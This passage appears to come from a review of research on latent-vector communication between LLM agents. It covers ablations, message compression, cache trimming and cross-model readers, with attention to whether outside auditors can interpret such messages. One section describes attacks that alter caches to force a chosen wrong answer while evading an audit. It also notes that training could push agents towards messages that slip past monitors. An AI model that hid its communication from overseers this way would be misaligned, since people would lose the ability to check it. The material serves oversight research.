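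Du and colleagues compared the right message with several substitutes. The table shows how often the receiver completed the task, averaged over three runs. "Seen" and "unseen" are ALFWorld's two sets of test tasks.

| What the receiver got | Qwen2.5-7B, seen | Qwen2.5-7B, unseen | Llama 3.1 8B, seen | Llama 3.1 8B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right message | 70.5% | 65.4% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| The same plan as text | 64.3% | 62.4% | 62.9% | 60.8% |
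| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% | 63.6% | 58.4% |
| Mismatched message | 61.4% | 61.9% | 65.0% | 63.4% |
| Right message plus noise | 63.8% | 63.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| Rotated message | 57.9% | 63.7% | 57.9% | 63.4% |
| Random vectors, same mean and covariance | 65.7% | 64.9% | 60.7% | 64.9% |

The content effect ranges from 3.5 to 9.1 points, so the receiver uses something specific to the task. The advantage over text is smaller than it appears in the table, because models fine-tuned on complete written plans came within 0.1 to 3.3 points of Interlat.

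The rotated messages keep the mean and covariance of the originals, but the receiver hasn't learned to undo the rotation. On seen tasks, the receiver did worse with rotated messages than with no message, so it depends on particular directions, as the logit lens does. But on unseen tasks, it did better with rotated messages than with no message. For Qwen, random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the correct message came within half a point of that message's score. The mean may be useful because it indicates the kind of task. When Du and colleagues plotted the mean states, the states clustered by kind of task, such as heating an object or cleaning one.

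Without the separation loss, Qwen's success rate on seen tasks fell to 58.8%, and Du and colleagues report that the receiver learned to ignore the messages. The sender was the same in both cases, so a tool applied to its states would have found just as much information in the ignored messages. An outsider therefore couldn't tell from the sender's states alone whether the receiver used the messages. Lowe and colleagues had found the same gap between what messages contain and what receivers use in their game-playing agents. A mismatched-message test on the version of Interlat without the separation loss would confirm that its receiver ignored the messages.

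### What the written plan tells a human reader

Interlat's full-length messages should be easy to read. Each vector is the state from which the sender chose a token of its plan, so applying the sender's output matrix to the vector gives the token probabilities it chose from. Training the receiver and the adapter doesn't change these states, and the plan is also available as text.

The alignment loss adds some assurance about the receiver's behaviour. Its main term is

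$$\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid H)\,\|\,p_{\text{plan}}(\cdot \mid P)\big)$$

where P is the written plan. This term is large when the message makes the receiver likely to do something that the plan makes unlikely. The plan is therefore a reasonable first guess at what the message will lead the receiver to do.

But the loss doesn't keep the code readable. It depends only on the receiver's outputs, so rotating every message and then undoing the rotation would leave the loss unchanged. It is also an average over training examples, which allows rare departures from the plan, and its weight is at most 0.2, while the separation loss has a weight of up to 1. The receiver doesn't simply do what the text would have led it to do. With Qwen on seen tasks, the success rate was 6.2 points higher with the latent message than with the same plan in text, and someone who read only the plan would miss whatever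 caused that difference.

### From hundreds of vectors to eight

A full Interlat message contains about 440 vectors. To shorten it, Du and colleagues trained a new sender that skips the written plan and produces between 8 and 128 vectors in a loop like Coconut's. They froze the receiver and the adapter and trained the sender on three goals. The receiver should predict the correct response, its predictions should match those it makes with the full message, and the short and full messages should have similar average directions after passing through the adapter.

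| Message | Qwen2.5-7B, seen | Qwen2.5-7B, unseen | Llama 3.1 8B, seen | Llama 3.1 8B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | 70.5% | 65.4% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| 128 vectors | 68.1% | 62.9% | 66.5% | 66.4% |
| 8 vectors | 66.4% | 60.5% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| None | 62.1% | 62.2% | 63.6% | 58.4% |

With Qwen, a message of eight vectors takes 0.2 seconds to produce, compared with 9.2 seconds for the full message. The shorter message keeps about half of the full message's benefit for Qwen on seen tasks and for Llama on unseen ones, but little or none for Qwen on unseen tasks and Llama on seen ones. If a reader found little in such a message, that might be because it contains little information.

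Du and colleagues argue that the short messages keep several plans open. They converted each vector into token probabilities and found that the trained sender's probabilities stayed spread over several tokens for 32 steps, while those of untrained models soon concentrated on a single token.

The rotation argument suggests another explanation. A vector that has drifted away from the vocabulary's directions can produce a spread-out list even if its content is definite, as the message for 30 does at 45°. Such drift is possible because the compression losses don't require the vectors to predict tokens, although the frozen receiver limits it. The different next tokens in a list may also belong to the same plan.

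Longer successful runs don't show that a message contains several plans, though Du and colleagues also interpret them as a sign of exploration. Qwen's successful runs on seen tasks were longest with no message, averaging 10.2 steps, compared with 9.4 with latent messages and 8.8 with text.

For this analysis, Du and colleagues report how concentrated the token probabilities are, but not which tokens are most probable. Those tokens could show whether the short messages are readable. They also trained groups of three small Qwen agents end to end, with 32 vectors per message. The best group completed 62.9% of seen tasks, compared with 61.2% for the same arrangement using text. The rotation argument applies most directly to these groups, because senders and receivers can change together, but the paper doesn't report any attempt to decode their messages.

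### Trimming a cache

Developers can also compress a message without any training. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (Li, An and Du, 2026) shortens the caches that LatentMAS agents pass on. Its method ranks the positions in each sender's prompt by how much attention they receive from the sender's latent thoughts. It keeps the top 32, which is 10% to 20% of the prompt, and passes on the latent thoughts unchanged.

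When each attention head chose its own positions, Qwen3-4B lost an average of 2.7 points across seven benchmarks. The loss was below one point for the 8B and 14B models. To recover some of it, Li and colleagues take the part of the deleted values that the retained values can't express, condense it into one vector δ per head, and add δ to every retained value. If the receiver pays attention $a_t$ to position t, it then gets

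$$\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{kept}} a_t (v_t + \delta) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{kept}} a_t v_t + \delta \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{kept}} a_t$$

The receiver therefore gets a blend of the deleted material but can't attend to any one deleted word. This correction recovered about half of the 4B model's loss and made little difference to the larger models.

Li and colleagues evaluated the method by accuracy and cost, but it probably also affects outside readers. Wang and colleagues' reader found the private value in the part of the cache that covered the prompt, and trimming might delete that part while keeping latent thoughts that are harder to interpret. If each head keeps different positions, there is also no single list of retained words to inspect. Adding δ shifts all the retained values, so a reader trained on full caches might need retraining. A developer can avoid these problems by logging the cache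 before trimming it.

A trimmed message can remain useful. When Li and colleagues passed the receiver only the latent thoughts and the first four prompt positions, Qwen3-8B scored 89.8% on GSM8K, versus 92.0% with the full cache. But the receiver also had the question, so this doesn't show that the thoughts contained the information needed to answer it.

### What a reader's own compression hides

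A reader may compress a message too, which creates blind spots. Wang and colleagues' audit applies a linear map f to the cache before reading it. If a change u satisfies f(u) = 0, then

$$f(m + u) = f(m) + f(u) = f(m)$$

and the audit can't detect the change. For example, f averages the positions in each record of the private log, so raising one position and lowering another by the same amount leaves the average unchanged. The receiver attends to the positions separately and can still respond to the difference.

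Wang and colleagues searched for small changes to the cache that would make the receiver give a chosen wrong answer and would go undetected by the audit. An attack counted as successful if it did both. They limited the change in each layer to 3% of that layer's size.

| Attack | Audit reads the message | Audit reads the receiver's state |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only layers the audit skips | 69.9% | 33.3% |
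| Changes that cancel in the averages | 69.9% | 57.7% |
| Optimised against the audit itself | 70.3% | 71.1% |

Reading the receiver's state helped against the two attacks that exploited blind spots, but not against the one that optimised the cache with full knowledge of the audit. High accuracy on ordinary messages doesn't show that a reader will work on messages designed to get past it. If developers rewarded agents for passing such an audit, training might also push them towards messages that get past it, even if nobody intended this.

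### Moving between models

A latent message from one model usually can't go straight into another, since models can differ in width, number of layers and the directions they use to represent information. *Agent Primitives* (2026), which passes caches between agents, avoids this problem by restricting its experiments to agents that run the same model.

With training, a receiver can learn to use hidden states from another model family. Du and colleagues trained a Llama receiver on Qwen's hidden states, and it completed 71.0% of seen tasks and 71.4% of unseen ones. They describe this as a stronger gain than with messages from the same family, but a Llama receiver trained on Llama's own states scored 70.7% and 70.9%, so the difference could be chance. An outside reader should still start with the sender's output matrix, because the receiver's matrix wasn't made for those states. A connection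 between models can also fail to deliver content. Cheng and colleagues found that Cache-to-Cache did not convey the sender's private facts.

A reader trained on one model can also be adapted to another. Wang and colleagues froze a reader trained on one CODI model and trained only a linear map from the other model's continuous thoughts into it. With 100 or 300 labels, the transferred reader beat both a two-layer probe and a reader trained from scratch. This held in both directions between GPT-2 and Llama 1B, both for questions about the model's final answer and for questions about whether a number belonged to the reference solution. On the latter, the transferred readers scored above chance, while those trained from scratch stayed near it.

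Undoing a rotation also takes a linear map, so this fits the idea that different models can store similar information along different directions. Sharing a reader between models can help even when labels are plentiful. A reader trained on both models identified Llama's final answer 75.0% of the time, compared with 72.1% for one trained on Llama alone.

The conditions were favourable because both models had learned to reason through CODI on similar maths problems. The experiment also used continuous thoughts, not messages. Agents that developed a code through task success alone might organise the information differently, so a linear map might be too simple. Someone would also need to label the first hundred messages, which is easy when they concern known numbers but much harder when they concern an agent's intentions.
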